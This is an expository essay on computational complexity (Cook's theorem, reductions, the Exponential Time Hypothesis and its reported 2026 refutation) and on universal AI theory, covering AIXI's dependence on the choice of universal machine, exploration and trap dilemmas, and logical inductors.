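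A RAM that multiplies numbers of any length in one step can solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in PSPACE, since a Turing machine can try one assignment after another, reusing the same memory. So satisfiability has a known polynomial-time algorithm on this RAM. This doesn't settle whether P = NP, because nobody knows how to simulate this RAM on a Turing machine in polynomial time.

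### How completeness proofs build on each other

Cook used satisfiability to show that deciding whether one network is contained in another is also NP-complete. The first network in his construction had a line between every two points, so the problem was Clique, apart from some extra parts that he attached to the points. Richard Karp included Clique in his 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems.

The reduction from 3-SAT to Clique draws a point for every literal in every clause. It connects two points if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, and it sets k to the number of clauses. For the formula (x or y) and (not x or y), this gives four points:

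- x in the first clause has a line to y in the second, but none to "not x".
- y in the first clause has lines to both literals in the second.

Here k is 2, so any line is a clique of the right size. The line between the two y's corresponds to making y true. In general, a clique of size k must contain one point from each clause, because points from the same clause have no line between them. Its literals never contradict each other, so we can make them all true, which satisfies every clause. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in each clause, and taking one such literal from each clause gives a clique. A formula with 100 clauses becomes a network with at most 300 points and 44,550 lines.

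With this reduction, every problem in NP reduces to Clique through 3-SAT. The exponents multiply, as they do with Cobham's composed programs. If the first reduction takes nᵃ steps and the second takes mᵇ steps on an input of length m, the second takes at most about nᵃᵇ steps on the output of the first. A formula of length n⁸ᵃ becomes a network whose description has length about n¹⁶ᵃ, because the number of possible lines grows as the square of the number of clauses.

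Someone can now prove that a new problem is NP-complete without thinking about a Turing machine, by showing that the problem is in NP and finding one reduction from Clique to it. If that reduction cubes the length, the whole chain has exponent 48a. The next person can start from the new problem instead of Clique. Every chain has a fixed number of links, so its total exponent is fixed.

Translating directly in both directions between all of Karp's 21 problems would take 21 × 20 = 420 reductions. With Cook's theorem, 20 more reductions are enough, one for each problem other than satisfiability. In his 1983 lecture, Cook pointed to a list of 300 problems and added that nobody had proved that any natural problem in NP takes more than linear time on a general-purpose machine. Theorists had learned how the problems relate to each other, but they still knew almost nothing about how hard any one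 of them is.

### Was it invariance that made the theory cumulative?

The history suggests that invariance was not enough to produce Cook's theorem. In 1964, seven years before the theorem, Cobham had defined the class of polynomial-time functions and noted that it was the same on all the usual machines. Cook's notes from a course he was teaching at Berkeley in January 1967 survive in *A Survey of Classes of Primitive Recursive Functions* (2017), a transcription by Bruce Kapron. They describe Cobham's class, which Cook calls L, and its definition without machines, as well as a larger class, L⁺, of functions that a nondeterministic Turing machine can compute in polynomial time. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next moves, and for a decision problem it accepts if some sequence of choices leads to "yes". A certificate can be a list of those choices, so the decision problems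 in L⁺ are the ones in NP.

Cook wrote that nondeterminism seemed likely to make the machine more powerful, but that this might be difficult to prove. Kapron believes this is the earliest discussion in print of how P and NP are related. The question also appears in a table at the end of the notes, which lists the operations that keep each class unchanged. Cook put a question mark in the entry for whether it also takes polynomial time to find out if at least one number up to a given limit passes a polynomial-time test. An answer would settle P versus NP.

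Cook had both P and NP in 1967, but no complete problem and no reductions. The notes treat them as two of many classes in a chart of which classes contain which, with several question marks. A reader could not have used the notes to learn anything about Clique.

Manuel Blum's theory, also from 1967, was more independent of machines than anything in Cook's notes. Blum built on axioms that Michael Rabin had suggested in 1960. He assumed a list of all programs and a cost for each program on each input, and asked for only two things:

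- The cost is defined exactly when the program halts.
- Given a program, an input and a number, an algorithm can decide whether the cost equals that number.

Running time satisfies both conditions on every machine discussed so far, including the parallel ones and the RAM that multiplies in one step. Memory use also satisfies them, if it counts as undefined for a program that loops forever.

From these few assumptions, Blum proved the speed-up theorem, which shows that some decision problem has no best program, even approximately. For any program that solves it with complexity t, another solves it with complexity of about log t on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be improved in the same way, and so on forever. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently found the gap theorem, which shows that for some limits t, raising the limit to 2ᵗ doesn't let a machine solve any new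 problems. The hierarchy theorems for RAMs and Turing machines avoid such limits by covering only those that a machine can compute quickly.

But the axioms don't determine how hard Clique is. We can take a program that solves it by trying every group of k points and assign that program a complexity of 0 on every input, leaving the complexity of all other programs unchanged. Both axioms still hold, because the program always halts and we can check whether its complexity equals a given number. We can do the same for any solvable problem, so no theorem that follows from the axioms alone can show that a particular problem is hard. The axioms don't fix the class of problems solvable in polynomial time either, since they also allow the multiplying RAM.

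Blum's theory therefore required too little of a machine to support theorems about particular problems, while the invariance thesis requires just enough to keep P fixed. Theorists also needed a way to translate between problems that preserves P and can be chained. They needed one problem, satisfiability, that is flexible enough to describe any computation but simple enough to translate into others. Finally, they needed many problems that people already cared about and had failed to solve, and Karp supplied those within a year.

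Invariance may not be necessary if everyone agrees on one machine. Bill Gasarch describes an example in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The problem 3SUM asks whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. A clever algorithm takes about n² steps, and theorists conjectured that no algorithm takes n^(2 − ε) for any ε > 0. Around 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM under translations that take linear time. A simulation that squares the running time would turn n^1.9 into n^3.8, so the general simulations can't carry such results from one machine to another. Researchers in this area can build on each other's work because nearly all of them use the word RAM. Because of invariance, researchers who study NP-completeness don't have to agree on a machine.

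### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

We can't infer from NP-completeness how much longer than polynomial time satisfiability takes. By the 2010s researchers had improved considerably on trying all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables. Kovacs-Deak (2021) cites an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes about 1.3303ⁿ steps, or 2.5 × 10¹² for 100 variables, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every assignment. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that such progress must eventually stop. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some c > 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under the strong version, SETH, the best possible running time for k-SAT, which allows k literals per clause, gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k grows: for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm takes 2^((1 − ε)n) steps.

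Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that, for any fixed k, decides k-SAT in time at most 2^(c·n log log n/√(log n)) times a polynomial in the size of the formula, where c is a constant. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent divided by n falls to zero as n grows, but very slowly. If we ignore c, the exponent is still n/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both companies checked their results with the proof assistant Lean.

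Neither 1999 hypothesis specifies a machine, but this is harmless for ETH. Suppose ETH is false on one machine, meaning that the machine can solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0. Suppose also that a second machine can simulate the first by raising the running time to a fixed power q. To solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps on the second machine, we simulate the first machine's algorithm that takes 2^((c/q)·n) steps. The simulation takes 2^((c/q)·n·q) = 2^(cn) steps. This works for every c, so ETH is false on the second machine too. Factors polynomial in the length of the formula don't matter, because a formula with n variables has at most on the order of n³ different clauses. If each machine can simulate the other in this way, ETH has the same truth value on both.

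The argument fails for SETH because the constant in the exponent matters. If a RAM could solve k-SAT in 2^(0.6n) steps for every k, SETH would be false on RAMs. The Turing machine in Cook and Reckhow's simulation would take up to 2^(1.2n) steps, which is worse than trying every assignment, so SETH might still be true on Turing machines. A more efficient simulation could rule this out, but the general simulations don't.

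The refutation of SETH holds on all these machines. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time below 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough, and this remains true after squaring the running time. The simulations alone could not have guaranteed that SETH would have the same truth value on every machine.

One consequence of the new algorithm does depend on the machine. Fortnow credits Bernardo Subercaseaux with observing that an ordinary Turing machine can now simulate T steps of a nondeterministic one with several tapes in slightly less than exponential time. For a nondeterministic RAM, Cook and Reckhow's method first converts the T steps into about T² Turing machine steps. The simulation then takes time 2 to a power slightly below T², which is much slower than trying all the choices directly.

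### What lost its support

Theorists had used ETH and SETH to derive many lower bounds that they couldn't prove outright. Three of Fortnow's examples are in different positions now:

- **Clique on n points.** If ETH were true, this would take at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. The bound is now false. We can write Clique as a 3-SAT formula with a variable for each point, a clause for each missing line and a circuit that counts the chosen points. The number of variables is proportional to n, so the new algorithm applies.
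- **Cliques of a small size k.** Trying all groups of k points takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that the exponent couldn't grow more slowly than k. This bound has lost its support, but it may still be true.
- **Orthogonal vectors.** The problem is to find two perpendicular vectors among n given ones whose dimension grows slightly faster than log n. SETH implied that this takes close to n² steps. The refutation removes that argument without supplying a faster algorithm.

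Whether a faster satisfiability algorithm speeds up another problem depends on how many variables that problem's formula needs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network. The natural formula for this requirement needs on the order of n log n variables, so the new bound exceeds 2ⁿ. The general construction from Cook's theorem needs even more variables, on the order of T². Fortnow notes that the best algorithm for the Traveling Salesman problem still takes about 2ⁿ steps, and that a speed-up for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^o(1), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

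The new algorithms are also useless in practice. Using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store.

Many of the lost lower bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under a weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, satisfiability on inputs of length L takes more than 2^(L^(1 − ε)) steps for every ε > 0. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n, so they don't contradict the hypothesis. It also has the same truth value on all polynomially related machines. For example, squaring the running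 time only doubles the exponent L^(1 − ε), and for long inputs the doubled exponent is below L^(1 − ε/2).

Brunner and colleagues show how to transfer the hypothesis along a reduction. If the reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of size sᵇ, the target problem takes more than 2 to the power N^(1/b − ε) steps, where N is the size of the instance. The reduction to Clique produces at most three points per clause, so b = 1, and Clique on n points should take more than 2 to the power n^0.99 steps. If we measure the network by its number of lines, b = 2 and the exponent on N drops to just under 1/2. The values of b multiply along a chain of reductions, so another reduction that squares the size would lower the exponent to just under 1/4. This loss doesn't affect theorems about NP-completeness, but it weakens a lower bound with each reduction.

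NP-completeness needed no repair, because it never depended on ETH. Calling Clique NP-complete means that certain translations exist, and Cook and Karp proved that they do without assuming anything about how hard satisfiability is. P ≠ NP is a conjecture, but ETH was a much stronger one. P ≠ NP would be false only if satisfiability had a polynomial-time algorithm, and a running time of 2 to a power just below n is far from polynomial.

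Gasarch sees another difference, which is that if satisfiability were in P, every other problem in NP would be too. He finds this a more compelling reason to believe P ≠ NP than the long record of failed attempts. Two years earlier, he had written that he wished for a theorem like Cook's to support ETH, the 3SUM conjecture and a conjecture about shortest paths. All three were refuted in October 2026. Three cases don't prove much, particularly since these conjectures were also easier to refute than P ≠ NP. Lowering the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount was enough to refute the 3SUM conjecture, and Anthropic's algorithm takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps, which for a million numbers is about 1% less than n², ignoring constants.

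The translations between problems also remained useful after the 3SUM conjecture failed. Theorists built them to show that 15 to 20 problems were as hard as 3SUM, and the same translations now give each of those problems an algorithm faster than n².

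## AIXI and its dependence on the choice of universal machine

AIXI is the agent framework closest to complexity theory, because its definition includes a universal machine, one that can run any program written for any other machine of its kind. There are infinitely many universal machines, so we can ask nearly the same question about AIXI as about P, namely whether a theorem that holds for AIXI on one universal machine also holds on another.

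### The agent and its formula

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which we can take to be between 0 and 1. AIXI doesn't know how the environment works, but it assumes that some program q computes the observations and rewards from the actions. It also assumes that it is not part of the environment that q describes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this last assumption.

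Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. Split in two, it reads:

```
choose aₖ to maximise  Σ(oₖrₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ)  [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

W = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ
```

Here U is the universal machine, ℓ(q) is the length of q in binary digits and m is the agent's lifetime. The formula is easiest to read from the end. W is the weight of one complete history, added up over all the programs that would produce it. A 10-digit program adds about a thousand times as much weight as a 20-digit one. The square brackets contain the total reward from the current cycle onward. The sums average this reward over everything the environment might return, and the maxima are there because AIXI is assumed to choose its best action in every later cycle. Sums and maxima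 alternate because AIXI sees each observation before it chooses the next action.

Suppose AIXI has to say whether strings are palindromes, and it considers only two programs. Program A is 10 bits long and gives a point for every "yes". Program B is 15 bits long and gives a point for every correct answer. A starts with 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of B, so AIXI answers "yes" to everything at first. When it says "yes" to 0111 and gets no point, A no longer fits the history, so AIXI rules it out. From then on AIXI answers correctly.

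Leike and Hutter (2015) use a more general version in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They multiply each reward by a discount factor that shrinks over time, so the agent needs no fixed lifetime, and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected rescaled total. They also combine all the programs into a weighted sum called a universal mixture, ξ = Σ w_ν ν, in which every computable environment ν has a positive weight w_ν. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ.

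Hutter argued that this definition fully determines what AIXI does once we fix the possible actions and observations, the lifetime and the universal machine, which can be "any reasonable U". *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) still describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free". The main remaining parameter is the universal machine.

### Why the machine hardly matters for prediction

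The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x on the machine U. The invariance theorem limits how much this length depends on U, which was a good reason to think that any reasonable U would do.

The proof takes a few lines. Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can run any program written for V, there is a fixed string t, the translator, such that U does the same with t followed by p as V does with p alone. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on V. Then t followed by p prints x on U, so

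```
K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + ℓ(t)
```

Swapping the machines gives the same inequality with a translator in the other direction. Neither translator depends on x, so if both have 2,000 digits, the two complexities differ by at most 2,000, however long x is.

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method of prediction also has this property. It assigns a string x the probability M_U(x) that U, given random coin tosses as its program, prints something beginning with x. With probability 2^(−ℓ(t)), the tosses begin with the translator t, which makes U behave like V from then on. M_U(x) is therefore at least 2^(−ℓ(t)) times M_V(x). *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) uses this inequality to compare predictors.

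A factor of 2^(−2,000) leads to few extra prediction errors. Suppose a program with K digits prints an infinite sequence, and a predictor always guesses the next digit that M_U makes more probable. When a guess is wrong, the true digit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence so far at least halves. That probability never falls below 2^(−K), because the coin tosses produce the program with that probability. It can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K errors in the whole infinite sequence. Changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translator, which here allows at most 2,000 more errors.

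According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine. The constant can still matter when there are only a thousand digits to predict. Young notes that a poor enough machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

The guarantee also requires an exact predictor, which no computer can run. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied approximations, such as those trained networks might provide, whose predictions are a distance of η bits from the exact ones. They proved that the total error in an environment whose shortest program has K digits can reach the order of K + η·2^K. A translator that adds 10 digits to K could therefore multiply the second term by about a thousand. Averaged over environments by prior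 weight, the extra error is only on the order of η, so large errors occur only in environments that the prior makes improbable.

### A threat that the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no invariance theorem. Their main counterexample, which they call the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as answering "yes" to every palindrome question.

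Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first action that differs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then choose a small number ε and mix ν with ξ. With ε = 0.01, the new mixture is

```
ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ = 0.5·ν + 0.005·ξ
```

The weights sum to 0.505, which is allowed because the definition only requires a total of at most 1. Every computable environment has a positive weight in ξ, so it also has one in ξ′. The new mixture is therefore universal, and AIXI can use it as its prior.

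Now suppose that the agent has followed π through some history h. Both ν and ξ gave h the same probability, since they differ only after disobedience. By Bayes' rule, the updated weight of ν is

```
0.5·ν(h) / (0.5·ν(h) + 0.005·ξ(h)) = 0.5 / 0.505 ≈ 0.990
```

This is 1/(1 + ε), whatever h is. After a million cycles of obedience, AIXI still assigns the threat a probability of 99%, because nothing it has observed is evidence for or against the threat.

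If AIXI deviates from π, its expected value is 0 under ν and at most 1, the maximum, under ξ. Since ξ has the remaining weight of ε/(1 + ε), deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099. If AIXI obeys, ν and ξ give the same probabilities for what follows, so obeying is worth the expected value of π under ξ. As long as this is more than 0.01, π's action is the only optimal one.

If half of the strings are palindromes, a far-sighted AIXI that always says "yes" expects a value of about 0.5. It learns to predict exactly which answers will earn nothing but gives them anyway, because it values a "no" at 0.0099 or less. Leike and Hutter's own example is a policy that predicts every third digit of a sequence correctly. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior gets a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half.

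An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem. When it knows that a string is not a palindrome, it expects almost no reward for saying "yes", so it has little to lose by saying "no".

### Seven digits

We can build a machine U′ with this kind of prior directly. U′ reads the first seven digits of its program and runs the rest on U. Unless all seven digits are 1, it replaces all rewards with 0 once the agent has departed from π. Only one of the 128 possible beginnings is all 1s, so environments without the threat share a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008.

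For ε = 0.01, the translator that lets U′ run ordinary programs for U is the seven-digit string 1111111. Leike and Hutter give its general length as −log₂ ε, rounded up. The translator in the other direction has to contain a description of π, which is also short if π is a policy as simple as "always say yes".

If a seven-digit program can translate between two universal machines, switching machines causes a predictor to make at most seven more errors, but it can cause AIXI to keep giving the wrong answer forever to every string that isn't a palindrome.

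With a small enough ε, Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's value as close as they like to that of any computable policy, in every environment at once. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal mixture.

### Two more bad machines

The indifference prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m cycles. The universal machine reads m extra digits at the start of its program and flips the agent's action in every cycle where the matching digit is 1. With m = 2, the extra digits are 00, 01, 10 or 11, all with the same weight. If the agent plays 10, the environment receives 10, 11, 00 or 01, respectively. If it plays 00, the environment receives the same four sequences in a different order. The agent's choices don't change what it expects, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks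 ties.

This machine is less worrying than the dogmatic one because its translator has m digits and so grows with the agent's lifetime. If we fix the machine and then lengthen the lifetime, the result no longer applies. A predictor has a similar problem, since a machine without programs shorter than m digits does not guarantee fewer than m errors.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds a third example, for AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI. Before AIXItl uses a program, it needs a proof that the program never overstates the reward it will achieve. Leike alters the universal machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and outputs an impossibly high reward if it finds one. Assuming that the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so the altered machine computes exactly what the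 original did and the translator has length zero. But a proof that a program never overstates its reward would now imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that the axioms can't prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore never finds a program it can use.

### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

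```
intelligence of π = Σ w_ν · (value of π in ν)
```

This sum is the value of π in the mixture ξ, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score, with AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence.

The ranking depends on using the same machine for the agent and the test. For AIXI on any given machine, we can define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If a new mixture gives this environment 99% of the weight and ξ the remaining 1%, AIXI scores at most 0.01 on the new scale, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that if we instead keep the original scale and give AIXI a dogmatic prior, its score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the scale is based on a suitable machine, a policy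 of doing nothing has almost the maximum intelligence score.

*From AGI to ASI* argues that the universal prior is derived from first principles and is not arbitrary. That may be true of the rule that shorter programs get more weight. But a program's length depends on the machine it is written for, and the principles don't determine which machine to use.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for any choice of universal machine, but only because every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose a rival policy did at least as well as some policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0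 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

In a 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the prior, and that AIXI is therefore a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine. Ten years after the first of these negative results, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed in such a wide range of environments.

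### Why a constant that is harmless to a predictor can trap an agent

A translator gives a bound on intelligence scores, but the bound excludes almost nothing. If U′ can run programs for U with a seven-bit translator, every environment keeps at least 1/128 of its weight. A policy that scores 0.9 on U then scores at least 0.9/128, or about 0.007, on U′, where scores range from 0 to 1. A predictor's probabilities may also shrink by a factor of 128, but each error at least halves the probability it assigned to the observations so far, so the change of machine raises the bound on its errors by only seven.

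The two also differ in what they can observe. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so a false hypothesis with a high weight soon loses that weight. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. If an action's expected reward under the prior is low enough, AIXI never takes that action and so never collects the evidence that would correct the prior.

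Laurent Orseau proved that on every universal machine, not just strange ones, there is some computable environment in which AIXI falls permanently short of the best policy. The choice of machine affects which environments these are. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another starts a run of zero rewards that is longer the later the agent tries it. AIXI eventually stops trying the second action. Another environment can behave identically up to that point and then start giving a reward of 1 for the second action. Because AIXI no longer tries that action, it keeps receiving 0.5. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

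### Making the agent explore

The obvious repair is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, switches to a phase of pure exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from one. Its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior, provided that its planning horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken.

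Thompson sampling has no separate exploration phase. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment that the prior gives positive weight.

To see how this defeats the dogmatic prior, suppose the agent considers only two environments, one with the threat and one that rewards correct answers, with the same weights as before. It draws the second about once in 101 attempts. When it does, it answers "no" to a string that isn't a palindrome, receives a point, and permanently rules out the environment with the threat.

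The machine still affects how long this takes. With a seven-digit translator the agent needs on the order of 128 draws, but with a 50-digit one it needs about 10¹⁵. The theorem carries over from one machine to another, but it guarantees only that the shortfall tends to zero. Leike points out that the agent can do anything for any finite time and still meet such a condition.

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. In another of Leike's examples, the agent chooses among many levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that discounts the future enough should keep pulling the first lever. With 1,000 candidates for the best lever, Thompson sampling tries about 500 on average before it finds the right one, which gives only 0.01 more per pull than the first.

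The most recent repair is AIQI, which Kim and Lee (2026) introduce in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIXI predicts what the environment will do and plans ahead, whereas AIQI predicts its own future reward for each available action, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, and occasionally acts at random. For any ε above zero, Kim and Lee can configure AIQI so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible, with probability 1. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this across all computable environments if ε is below 1/4.

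The amount of randomness can be small. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before it and ε is 0.1, Kim and Lee's theorem allows one random choice per 1,000 actions. The theorem assumes that AIQI's prior includes the correct prediction of its own rewards. This condition is circular because the rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the prior. Kim and Lee satisfy it using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can consult it.

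Kim and Lee also applied their method to Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its environment. An earlier proof that Self-AIXI is optimal relied on assumptions that Wyeth had criticised as unjustified. Kim and Lee proved a similar result without those assumptions by adding occasional random actions.

However, not all of AIXI's theorems hold for AIQI. Suppose another policy, such as a teacher who tried everything, produced the history so far. Hutter proved that if any policy can learn to act optimally from such a history, AIXI can. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI sometimes can't, because it may learn how much reward each action brings when the teacher chooses the later actions, rather than when AIQI chooses them.

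### When the threat is real

All these repairs assume that trying the forbidden action is worth the risk. Suppose that in the palindrome environment a single "no" really does bring a reward of 0 forever. AIXI with the dogmatic prior says "yes" and keeps earning about 0.5. AIQI, with the settings above and two possible answers, says "no" by chance about once in 2,000 answers, and after the first "no" it earns nothing. It still satisfies the theorem, because every policy is then worth 0 and AIQI is doing as well as possible.

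Leike states the general dilemma, in wording he credits to Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. The agent can only rule out that a trap hides a large reward by entering it. BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This is a serious defect for a theory of safe agents, since the guarantee that doesn't depend on the machine requires the behaviour that such a theory is supposed to prevent.

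One way to avoid this problem is to assume there are no traps. In an ergodic environment the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. If AIXI's prior covers only ergodic environments with finitely many states, and the agent plans further ahead over time, its value converges to the best possible. Exploring such an environment takes a roughly fixed number of steps. If that number is 1,000, exploration takes 10% of a plan that covers 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of one that covers a million, so it eventually becomes worthwhile under any prior.

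Both conditions matter. If every reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, all rewards more than about 460 steps away together have less than 1% of the total weight, however old the agent is. A threat of zero reward then works if it outlasts the agent's horizon, even if it isn't permanent. Leike notes that in this case AIXI can be locked into a dogmatic prior even when all the environments are ergodic. Someone also has to know in advance that the environment has no traps, which rules out any environment where the agent can break things or cause deaths.

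### The search for a natural machine

Instead of changing the agent, one could exclude the bad machines. The dogmatic machine looks contrived, and Leike and Hutter suggest that their examples could guide the search for a natural machine. But it is hard to define "natural" without already having chosen a machine.

In 2010, Markus Müller made the most systematic attempt to identify natural universal machines. He considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, where a move is more likely if the first machine can simulate the second with a short program. If the process had a stable distribution, the machines it visited most often would be the natural ones, since many others can simulate them with short programs. Müller proved that the process has no stable distribution.

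Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine. This limits how strong a threat can be. With the construction above, a one-digit translator gives the threat a weight of 1/2, so the threat can keep the agent on a policy only while that policy is worth more than about 0.5. But we still have to choose the reference machine, which could itself have a dogmatic prior.

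Averaging over all machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young proved that every such average equals the prior of some single universal machine, so choosing how much weight each machine gets amounts to choosing a machine.

The remaining option is for everyone to agree on the same reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes this for prediction, and people who prefer another programming language would supply an interpreter for that language. As with the word RAM and the 3SUM problem, a convention would let researchers build on each other's results without an invariance theorem. For prediction, it would also keep the constants small. For AIXI, it would settle which agent the name refers to, but someone would still have to prove that this agent explores enough, and Orseau's theorem shows that in some environments it doesn't.

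## Logical inductors: a theory of belief without actions

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to guess what a calculation will give. Real reasoners do, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such guesses. For example, if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every other statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. An agent that obeys these laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated a digit of π.

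Researchers had proposed many requirements for handling this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, but some of them conflict. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) list 17 and give an algorithm that satisfies 12. They designed it to meet only two: that a computer can run it, and that nobody can reliably win money by betting against it. The other ten follow from those two.

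### A market in mathematical statements

The theory has three parts:

- **The deductive process** is a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, it could list every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- **The market** is the reasoner's beliefs. Each day it sets a price for a share in every statement, which is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%.
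- **Traders** are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader must work out its trading rule for day n in time polynomial in n, and the number of shares it trades must change continuously with the prices.

On any day, there are many ways to label all statements true or false that are consistent with the published list, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these labellings, its possible net losses have a fixed limit but its possible net gains do not. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

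Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the statement on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. On day 10 it owns ten shares that cost $5 in total and are worth a dollar each, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its loss never exceeds $4.50 and its gain grows without bound, so this market is not a logical inductor.

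The criterion relaxes the standard set by an old argument for the laws of probability, which is that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them. That standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can win. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bookmakers who work in polynomial time.

### A trader that profits from a pattern

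Suppose a slow program prints a palindrome for every input n, but the axioms can't prove this general claim. For each n, the statement "the program prints a palindrome on input n" can still be proved by running the program. Suppose this proof appears on day 2ⁿ, and the market prices the nth statement at 60 cents on day n.

One trader buys a share in the day's statement if the price is below 80 cents, nothing if it is 90 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. It then waits for the proof before buying again. It buys on days 1, 2, 4 and 16, and sees the proofs on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. By then it has made four gains of 40 cents and never risked more than 60 cents. The next proof doesn't arrive until day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, but there is always another one, so the trader's gains have no limit.

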